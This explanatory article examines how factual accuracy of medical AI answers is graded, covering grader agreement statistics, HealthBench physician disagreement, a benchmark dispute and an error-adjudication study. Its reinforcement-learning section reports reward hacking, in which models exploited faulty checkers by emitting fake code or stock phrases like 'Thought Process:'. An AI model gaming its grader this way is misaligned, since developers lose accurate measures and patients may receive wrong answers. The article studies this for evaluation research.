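# Grading factual accuracy in specialized fields when experts are scarce or disagree

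## What grading for factual accuracy involves

Grading for factual accuracy means deciding whether an answer, or part of one, is correct. The grader may be a person or a language model. AI developers and researchers use the grades to measure how often a system makes mistakes, and increasingly to train it. Almost anyone with a search engine can grade answers about general knowledge, but in medicine, law and the sciences, qualified graders are scarce and expensive, and they often grade the same answer differently.

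Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how people take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and gets this (invented) reply: "Methotrexate is a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Doses usually start at 7.5 mg a day by mouth, and most patients also take folic acid to limit side effects." The only error is "day", which should be "week". The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) gives the usual range as 7.5 to 25 mg per week. Between July 2014 and June 2017, there were more than a hundred reports of EU patients taking the oral drug daily by mistake, and at least 18 of those cases were fatal.

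A layperson has no reason to question the word "daily", since people take most tablets every day. To catch the error, they would need a prompt to doubt the schedule and a reliable text to check it against. EMA's review found only a very small number of cases in which patients or relatives discovered the mistake by reading the package or leaflet. A rheumatologist already knows methotrexate's weekly schedule and mainly needs to read slowly. A medical degree alone may not be enough, because the review attributes some wrong prescriptions to hospital doctors on surgical and geriatric wards who were not used to once-weekly dosing. A model grader must either have learned the right schedule in training or have a text that states it. That text has to concern the right disease, because some cancer regimens do use methotrexate every day.

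Real cases can look just as harmless. Search Engine Journal reports that the Guardian showed Google's AI search summaries to health charities and medical experts for an investigation. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which sounds like ordinary healthy-eating advice. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and possibly dangerous. Google disputes the reporting and says many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

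### True, supported, complete

People use "accurate" for three properties of an answer, and a grader who checks only one can miss failures in the other two.

The plainest is truth. For rheumatoid arthritis, "7.5 mg a day" is false whatever else the reply gets right.

A grader also checks whether the cited source supports the statement. If the chatbot had linked its reply to a page on methotrexate in leukaemia, a grader who only compared the claim with the link might find daily dosing there and pass the claim. Even a good source can mislead a hurried reader. The UK medicines regulator's notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), for example, gives both schedules on one page. A reply with the correct weekly dose might also cite a page that deals only with folic acid. A statement that is correct but unsupported by the source it cites is called *misgrounded*. Petrova (2026),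 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't backed…*, reports an analysis in which about one claim in nine lacked support from its cited source, though some of those claims may well be true.

Grading also involves checking what the answer leaves out. If the reply were corrected to "7.5 mg once a week", it would be true and easy to source, but it would still lack the most important warning. The UK notice says prescribers should agree a day of the week with the patient, explain that more frequent doses can kill, and advise prompt medical help after an overdose. Leaving this out doesn't make any sentence in the answer wrong, so a grader can notice the gap only by checking the answer against a list of what a good one contains.

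Omissions can account for most of the danger. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 1,100 tasks built from general physicians' real requests for specialist advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. The researchers also scored a response that recommended nothing. A grader who checked only for false statements would have given it full marks, but it carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

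### Grades as scores and as rewards

When grades are used to measure accuracy, a missed error makes a model look more accurate than it is. If graders miss errors at the same rate in every model's answers, the scores will be too high, but the ranking of models may still be correct. The ranking may be wrong if one model's errors are harder to spot than another's.

In training, the grade changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. If the grader accepts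 two answers out of four, one with the daily dose and one with the weekly dose, training reinforces both equally.

Developers first applied this mainly to mathematics and code, where a program can compare the result with a known answer or run tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes its spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the reward comes from written criteria and model graders.

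A model can still learn from a grader that makes random mistakes. If a grader randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and it vanishes only when they add up to 1. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. However, a different model collapsed at 30%.

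A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, and a model can learn to produce that feature. A grader who misreads one dose in ten at random still gives correct doses higher scores on average. But if a grader never checks the unit of time, "a day" and "a week" always get the same score, so training does not push the model toward the correct one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, using a perfect checker and versions of it with deliberate faults. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the checker always rejected correct answers in one format, because the models stopped using that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any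 answer close enough to the right one, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so the models had nothing left to learn from and accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of the results. Training could collapse completely even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, so a low error rate before training is weak evidence that a checker is safe to use.

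These faults were planted in a toy task. Faults that come with a grader already in use can do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines such faults in tests for computer code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of leaky code tests in which the training reward rose by about 8 points while accuracy on fresh problems did not change, so the tests overstated progress without making the model worse. They also describe a worse case, in which certain stock openings could fool a model grader and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:". On their reading, the damage depends on whether the model can find and trigger the error. Human graders also have blind spots, and training can teach a model to convince them of wrong answers.

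### Measuring the graders

Someone who wants to know how good a grader is needs cases where the truth is already settled. Three rates then describe the grader's work. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the grader flags. *Precision* is the share of the grader's flags that are real errors. The *false positive rate* is the share of correct items that the grader wrongly flags. If 100 passages contain 8 errors, and a grader flags 5 passages of which 4 are truly wrong, recall is 4/8 or 50%, precision is 4/5 or 80%, and the false positive rate is 1/92, about 1%. (Work on reinforcement learning often uses "false positive" the other way round, for a wrong answer that the checker accepts.)

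In specialised fields the truth is often unsettled, so researchers compare graders with each other instead. The simplest measure, the percentage of items on which graders agree, is misleading when errors are rare. If two graders each flag 5 of 100 passages and have only 1 flagged passage in common, they agree on 92% of the passages, even though they agree on only 1 of the 9 that either of them flagged.

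| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A passes | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 passages out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who flagged 5 passages each at random would agree nearly as often. Both would flag a given passage with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so chance alone gives 0.905. Cohen's kappa, the usual *chance-corrected* measure, takes the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

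κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles more than two graders, is interpreted the same way. If the graders had shared no flags at all, they would still have agreed on 90 passages, and kappa would have been −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses a table with these same proportions to illustrate what statisticians call the paradox of high agreement and low kappa.

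Not everyone accepts that kappa is the right correction for chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that some agreements come from knowledge and some from luck, and that the share due to luck can only be estimated. Two careful readers who both pass 91 sound passages may have done so because they knew the passages were sound, but kappa gives almost no credit for that agreement. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance differently and gives 0.91 for the table above, where kappa gives 0.16. Because the two indexes differ so much on the same data, it is safer to look at flags and passes separately, as some statisticians recommend. The two graders made 10 flags between them, 2 of them on the same passage. They therefore agree on 20% of flags and about 96% of passes, and the figure for flags is the one that matters when the purpose is to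 find errors.

Agreement also does not show who is right. Nine passages in the example received at least one flag, and kappa is 0.16 regardless of which flags are correct. If those nine are the only passages with errors, each grader has perfect precision but a recall of 5/9, about 56%, and the remedy is to add graders. If the one shared flag marks the only real error, each grader has perfect recall but a precision of 20%, and adding graders would mostly add false alarms.

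### Too few experts, and experts who differ

Experts are scarce relative to the number of answers that need grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies that used model graders, calls expert annotation the gold standard but "slow and expensive", which limits the size of datasets and the speed of evaluation. Wu and colleagues had a panel of 29 physicians and 49 AI systems to test on 1,100 tasks. Grading one answer from each system to each task would have meant grading 53,900 answers, and developers keep releasing new systems. The panel instead rated the possible actions in each case once, and the researchers scored every system against those ratings.

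Experts would still disagree even if they were free and plentiful. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed gradings from a large set of medical AI evaluations and found that physicians split on 22.5% of them. These splits can have several causes, which call for different responses.

A grader may simply read past "a day" in an otherwise sound paragraph. Cecil and Freedman (2026) point out in *Beyond Majority Vote* that errors in long chatbot replies are often subtle and surrounded by mostly correct text, which makes them easy to miss. Showing the grader the suspect phrase should usually settle it. A majority vote can make things worse, because if only one of three graders notices the daily dose, the correct grade is outvoted.

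The question may also lack a fact that the grade depends on. If the patient doesn't say which disease they have, one physician might assume arthritis and fail the daily dose, while another assumes cancer and passes it. Both are reasoning properly, so adding the disease to the question would help resolve their disagreement, but having them read it again wouldn't.

Sometimes the profession has no settled answer. Two rheumatologists might differ over how quickly to raise a patient's dose, each for defensible reasons. Extra graders can show how opinion divides, but a single "correct" label would mark one of the defensible views as an error. These situations are hard to distinguish using only the grades. Borgohain and Mariathas add that the same physician might grade the same case differently on another day. Their data could not show how often this happens because nobody graded a case twice.

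The two problems also compound each other, since every second reading or extra opinion takes more of the experts' already limited time.

### Ways of grading

Researchers have tried several ways around these limits. Expert panels grade answers directly or write reference answers and criteria for others to apply. In two-stage annotation, the first annotators mark possible errors and another reviewer settles disputed items. Model graders judge answers in bulk, with or without a reference answer. Citation checking tests whether each source exists and supports the statement attached to it. Claim-by-claim methods split an answer into *atomic claims*, which each state a single fact, and check them separately. In planted-error tests, researchers insert known mistakes into a text and count how many a grader finds. Formal proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a proof written in a special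 logical language. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

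## Why physicians disagree about the same answer in HealthBench

HealthBench tests how well AI systems handle conversations about health. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released it in May 2025. They also published tens of thousands of grades from individual physicians, so other researchers can see how often physicians disagree about the same answer and test some explanations.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional. Physicians wrote a separate scoring guide, or rubric, for each conversation. A *rubric criterion* is one written requirement that an answer either meets or does not meet. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with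 negative points for things an answer should not do. AiNews reports 48,562 criteria in total.

To test a system, researchers collect its reply to the conversation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes. An invented rubric for the methotrexate question might look like this:

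| Criterion | Points | Reply with "7.5 mg a day" | Reply with "7.5 mg once a week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that patients take the drug once a week | +10 | not met | met |
| Warns that taking it more often can be fatal | +7 | not met | not met |
| Gives the usual starting dose | +5 | ? | met |
| Mentions folic acid | +3 | met | met |
| Tells the patient to take the drug daily | −10 | met | not met |

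The maximum score is 25 points. The weekly reply earns 18, or 72%, and misses the other 7 because it leaves out the warning. The daily reply gets 3 points for folic acid and loses 10 for the schedule, so it scores −7, or −28%.

The question mark could change that score. The reply that gives a daily dose contains the right number, so a physician who thinks the criterion is about the number would award 5 points and raise the score to −8%. Another would object that 7.5 mg a day is not a starting dose for arthritis. Both physicians have spotted the error, but they interpret the criterion differently.

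### Where physicians split

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade some of the replies. Each physician read a conversation, a reply and one criterion, then marked whether the reply met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

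The cases involve only 34 criteria, which OpenAI applied to many conversations. OpenAI kept a criterion for a conversation only if a majority of physicians agreed on it. Even when physicians agreed about what a good reply should do, they often disagreed about whether a particular reply had done it.

Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. Two graders who each marked "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). This gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, but the figure is rough because it pools criteria of very different difficulty.

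Borgohain and Mariathas then measured what makes the grades vary. The physician who graded a case accounts for only 2.4% of the variance, so differences in strictness between physicians explain little of it. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%.

The share of the variation that comes from disagreement is smaller than that last figure. The calculation had no separate term for the reply, so the unexplained part also includes ordinary differences in quality, where physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another does not.

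The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much variance comes from physicians grading the same case differently. For grades of 0 and 1, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of it lies between physicians who graded the same case. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from strictness leaves roughly 58 of the 81.8 points for disagreement or inconsistency over particular cases, which is still the largest component. The other 23 or so points reflect differences between replies that physicians agree on.

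Most of the obvious explanations for physicians' disagreement fail. The choice of criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split on a case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowers the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 medical specialties, none of the 300 pairs differed significantly. Physicians also did not seem to disagree less within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

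Physicians disagree more often about borderline replies. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the reply nearly always passed, and on 38.5% where it passed less than half the time. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since some graders must have disagreed about a reply with a middling pass rate. A smaller effect remained when the researchers calculated the pass rate without the case itself.

### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

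HealthBench can be used to compare missing facts and unsettled medicine as causes of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas matched those labels to 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
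| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of physicians disagreeing (cases with disagreement divided by cases without) were 28 to 72 for conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing and about 13 to 87 for conversations with no uncertainty. The odds were 2.55 times as high in the first group. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, although the confidence interval for its odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.25, does not rule out a modest one.

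Physicians agree just as often where medicine is unsettled, possibly because many criteria cover how a reply handles uncertainty rather than which treatment is best. Two rheumatologists who would raise a dose at different speeds can still agree that a reply mentions that practice varies. If that is the reason, the result is little evidence of how often experts would agree on the medical question itself.

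Supplying the missing context or telling graders what to assume would be easy, but it would resolve little of the disagreement. The labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still split on 13% of the cases with no uncertainty.

The data offer little evidence about the rest, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so any disagreement is a tie. A third opinion would at least show which view was less common. It would also help to know how often physicians disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline category.

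### Comparing the model grader with physicians

OpenAI argues that GPT-4.1 is a suitable grader because it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. This range is below the 77.5% of cases in which physicians did not split, so it must come from a different calculation.

One measure OpenAI reports is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". An F1 score combines precision and recall. A useless grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of the physicians' judgments, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

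These figures are good evidence that GPT-4.1 is not an outlier on the criteria tested. If OpenAI replaced one randomly chosen physician with the model, average agreement would hardly change.

Inferring how often the model is right from how often it agrees with physicians requires further assumptions. Suppose each physician is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68% of the time. A model that also agrees with physicians 68% of the time must be right 80% of the time, as often as a typical physician. A perfect grader would agree with them 80% of the time.

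The inference fails if the model and the physicians make the same mistakes. If most physicians wrongly pass a certain kind of reply, a model that also passes it will score well in the comparison, while a model that correctly fails it will lose agreement. The average also doesn't show where the model goes wrong, which matters if developers use the model's grades as rewards.

The check also covers only the 34 shared criteria, while most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Agreement on the shared criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on the others.

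OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists HealthBench among the company's current evaluations, along with HealthBench Professional, a harder successor from April 2026 built around clinicians' own tasks. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians reviewed each example over three phases. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and long answers lose points.

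GPT-5.4 also has the best score, in a version built for clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives it 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. A model that grades its own answers may favour them, so physicians' grades are a useful cross-check. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a separate panel of physicians had also rated answers from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by physicians, though OpenAI ran that comparison too. In September, it extended the approach to mental health with MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

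### Combining a small panel

Two graders per case is few, but most studies of medical AI don't use many more. Yang and Ko, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical answers from AI systems. The panels generally had five or fewer members, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Researchers then have to combine a few differing grades into one.

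**Majority vote** is the simplest method. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. Five such graders would reach 94%.

The gain from using a panel depends on graders making errors independently, and borderline cases undermine that independence. Suppose 60% of cases are so clear that every grader gets them right, and on the other 40% each grader's answer is no better than a coin toss. Each grader is then right on 80% of cases overall. The majority of three coin tosses is also right only half the time, so a panel of three is right on 80% of cases too, and adding more graders would change nothing.

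Voting can even lower accuracy. If graders are always right on the two-thirds of cases that are clear but right on only 40% of the rest, each grader again averages 80%, but a panel of three drops to about 78%. This could happen, for example, when a patient doesn't name their disease and most physicians assume the wrong one. A larger panel would then be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

Discussion lets graders explain their reasoning before they settle on a grade. It works well when one grader has noticed something the others missed, or when two have assumed different diseases. However, graders may defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The Delphi method reduces this risk by having panel members revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's anonymous responses. With either method, agreement at the end may hide a real difference of opinion, so the original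 grades are worth keeping.

**The Dawid–Skene model** gives more weight to graders who seem more reliable, without needing to know any correct verdicts. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as an example. It starts with a provisional verdict on each reply, such as the majority vote. It uses those verdicts to estimate how often each grader marks a good reply as bad and a bad reply as good. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is good, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

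Suppose the model has estimated that grader A is right 90% of the time and graders B and C 60% of the time. A marks a criterion as not met, while B and C mark it as met. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the calculation compares two products:

- If the criterion is met, A is wrong and B and C are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.
- If it is not met, A is right and B and C are wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.

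The second is four times as large, so the probability that the criterion is not met is 80%, and A outweighs the other two. However, the standard model also assumes that graders make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If B and C share a misconception, the model counts their agreement as evidence that they are reliable and gives less weight to a dissenter who is right. With two graders per case, the model has to estimate each grader's reliability from how often they agreed with other graders on other cases.

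Such weights could still help in HealthBench even though its physicians are similarly strict, because two physicians can pass the same share of replies while one of them picks the right replies far more often.

Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, tests experts on questions whose answers the analysts already know. Experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate for each unknown quantity, such as the share of patients who will have a side effect. The true value should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and above the high estimate 5% of the time. The test questions show how narrow an expert's ranges are and whether they contain the truth as often as they should. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and an expert whose ranges miss too often can get none.

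For met-or-not-met grades, researchers could apply the same idea by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work. This can expose a misconception that the whole panel shares, which voting and the Dawid–Skene model cannot do. But someone has to establish the correct answers first, and short tests are imprecise. A grader who is right 80% of the time will typically get 14 to 18 of 20 test cases right, a range too wide to distinguish good graders from slightly better ones.

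When physicians' disagreement is informative, researchers can also keep all the grades instead of combining them. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest doing this to distinguish a model that is plainly wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

### The dispute over general and clinical models

In June 2026, the choice of graders became part of a commercial dispute. A *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on all three tests.

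One test used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, with responses graded against an answer key. Another used 500 HealthBench conversations, which a panel of three AI models graded. The third used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three physicians from a group of 12 graded each answer in this third test for clinical correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

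On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. It argued that the general models had already seen the public test questions and their answers. It also said that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style. It gave an example, which Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, in which its tool scored 20% worse for not using a particular email header. The company pointed out that the authors had added the physicians' questions only after peer reviewers criticised the other two tests. Finally, it alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the authors had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and been refused.

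Oermann replied that the authors stood by the study and its results and had disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal require. He declined to comment further to Spichak. Palmer (2026) notes in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the authors had also acknowledged the limits of the public tests.

The objection that models may have already seen the questions is serious for MedQA and HealthBench. Kucharski found a similar worry in the published peer reviews, about "epistemic circularity" among benchmark design, scoring and the models. OpenEvidence raised the objection but has not applied it consistently. In September 2026 it announced that a new model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

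The objection cannot explain the result on the NYU questions, which were not public. But that test was small, its graders came from one institution, and outsiders cannot regrade the answers because the authors released only sample questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that this kind of overall judgment favours general models because they are more fluent.

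Three days after publication, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*.

| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from clinicians | 100, from NYU's internal GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence users |
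| Physicians grading | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Matched to questions by specialty | not as far as is known | yes |
| Task | score each answer separately | compare two answers |
| Collected the grades | NYU researchers | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians preferred | general models | OpenEvidence |

On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. Feng and colleagues analysed the data independently of the company, without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the physicians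 without accounts.

The larger panel did not produce much closer agreement. Physicians who saw the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but ratings counted as agreeing if they were within one step of each other on a five-point scale, which would happen 52% of the time if physicians chose at random. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities, and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

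Physicians also seem not to have checked facts closely. For each comparison they had to read two answers and rate them on five qualities, and the median time was 127 seconds. Length seems to have influenced the ratings, since every system did better than its rivals on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but a quick reader can also mistake detail for accuracy.

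Feng and colleagues also included 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians again preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 14.1 points. In the *Nature Medicine* study, AI graders had put OpenEvidence about 25 points behind GPT on questions from the same benchmark. The two studies used different model versions, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the source of the questions alone cannot explain the reversal, and the graders and their instructions are an obvious possible cause.

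The clinical tools did better than the general models in a third study, which measured harm. Palmer reports that in a July 2026 update to the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant, but Doximity, which makes one of them, still advertised that it had beaten OpenEvidence.

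## Errors in medical answers that first readers missed

Two physicians who agree that an answer is correct may both have missed the same mistake, and comparing their grades will not reveal it. In September 2026, Cecil and Freedman published a study designed to find such mistakes. They had people mark errors in chatbot answers, ran a model grader over the same text, and then paid other people to examine the passages where the first readings differed. They named the resulting dataset MDHJudgments.

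The answers respond to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infections. A language model drafted the questions, and a researcher picked the ones that seemed realistic. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote 401 of the 541 answers, some with instructions to be brief or to give medical evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 with an instruction to insert a factual error. This mixture contains many errors for graders to find, but its error rate can't be used to estimate how often chatbots err in ordinary use.

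The twenty *first-pass annotators* were six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical experts. Each rated an answer's overall accuracy from 1 to 3, then marked errors passage by passage. An error could be a wrong fact or a misstatement of how certain, risky or urgent something was. The annotators were told that most passages would probably be accurate and that they did not need to verify references. The researchers and students had to find at least one relevant web page for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they already knew.

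GPT-5 judged the same passages separately. Its prompt also said that errors were fairly rare and told it to be very confident before reporting one. It gave a yes-or-no verdict with a short reason.

Cecil and Freedman then sent some passages to *adjudication*, a second review to settle disagreements between graders. A passage qualified if the annotators had split over it or if GPT-5 had contradicted them. Two separate groups reviewed 834 passages: 21 general practitioners, who earned $130 an hour and answered from their own knowledge, and 156 fact-checkers, who earned $30 an hour and had to look for a reliable source. Both groups could see the earlier comments but not whether they came from a person or GPT-5.

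### One passage, step by step

In one question, a parent wonders whether treatment is working for a teenager who gets belly cramps and greasy, smelly stools after fatty food. The chatbot named Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, two inflammatory bowel diseases, among other possible causes. It wrote that either can stop the body absorbing food properly and lead to greasy stools.

GPT-5 objected that Crohn's disease can cause greasy stools, but ulcerative colitis usually doesn't, because it affects only the colon. The passage went to the adjudicators because of this objection.

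The general practitioner at first found no error, but after reading GPT-5's comment changed the verdict to a major error and wrote, "I was initially wrong". The gut absorbs fat long before the colon, so the answer should not have listed the two diseases together.

The fact-checker first said that the passage needed research. A Cleveland Clinic page on fatty stools listed Crohn's disease as a cause but not ulcerative colitis, and a separate search for ulcerative colitis found nothing useful. The fact-checker concluded that the missing evidence pointed to an error. This is weaker support than a source that contradicts the claim, since the page listed only some of the possible causes, but the dataset records an error in either case.

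The mistake is easy to miss because half of the statement is true and the two diseases often appear together in medical texts.

### How much each grader caught

To score the graders, Cecil and Freedman built a reference from both stages. If all the first readings of a passage agreed, the reference kept their label; otherwise it used the adjudicators' verdict. They made two versions, one for each group of adjudicators.

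| Grader | Adjudicators | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | general practitioners | 87% | 21% |
| One first-pass annotator | fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | general practitioners | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

A typical annotator caught only about one error in five, though most of their flags were right. GPT-5 caught far more but missed some errors that annotators had found, which is a reason to use both.

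Medical training did not seem to help:

| | AI researchers | Students | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, judged by general practitioners | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Recall, judged by fact-checkers | 35% | 23% | 11% |
| Precision, judged by general practitioners | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| Precision, judged by fact-checkers | 75% | 80% | 65% |

The gap between researchers and medical experts is too wide to be sampling noise, with 95% intervals of 29% to 44% and 9% to 14% in the general practitioners' version. But the comparison isn't a fair test of medical knowledge, because the groups read different passages that weren't randomly assigned. Only the medical experts were allowed to skip looking things up, and a clinician relying on memory may accept a statement because it sounds familiar. References may also explain part of the gap, since 29% of the researchers' comments were about them, compared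 with 21% of the medical experts'. Separating these explanations would require giving all three groups the same passages and the same duty to search.

### From 2% precision to 90%

Researchers who lack the resources for adjudication sometimes keep only the items on which their annotators agree and treat the shared label as true. When Cecil and Freedman tried this, 1,339 passages remained, of which the annotators had unanimously marked six as wrong. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but also roughly 240 passages that the annotators had passed. Measured against the shared labels, its precision was only 2%, which would make it seem too inaccurate to use.

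Adjudication showed that most of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were errors that the annotators had missed. With GPT-5's verdicts unchanged, its precision was then 90%.

Agreement between annotators can produce such a bad reference when each one misses most errors. Suppose two annotators each catch 21% of errors, independently of each other. Both catch 4% of the errors (0.21²), exactly one catches 33%, and both miss 62% (0.79²). Keeping only unanimous labels throws out the 33% as disputed and records the 62% as correct. A grader that flagged every error and nothing else would then get credit for only 4 of every 67 flags on the remaining passages, for a measured precision of under 7%.

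A developer who chose or trained a model grader on such labels would therefore favour one with the same blind spots as the annotators.

### Voting and pooling when most errors go unseen

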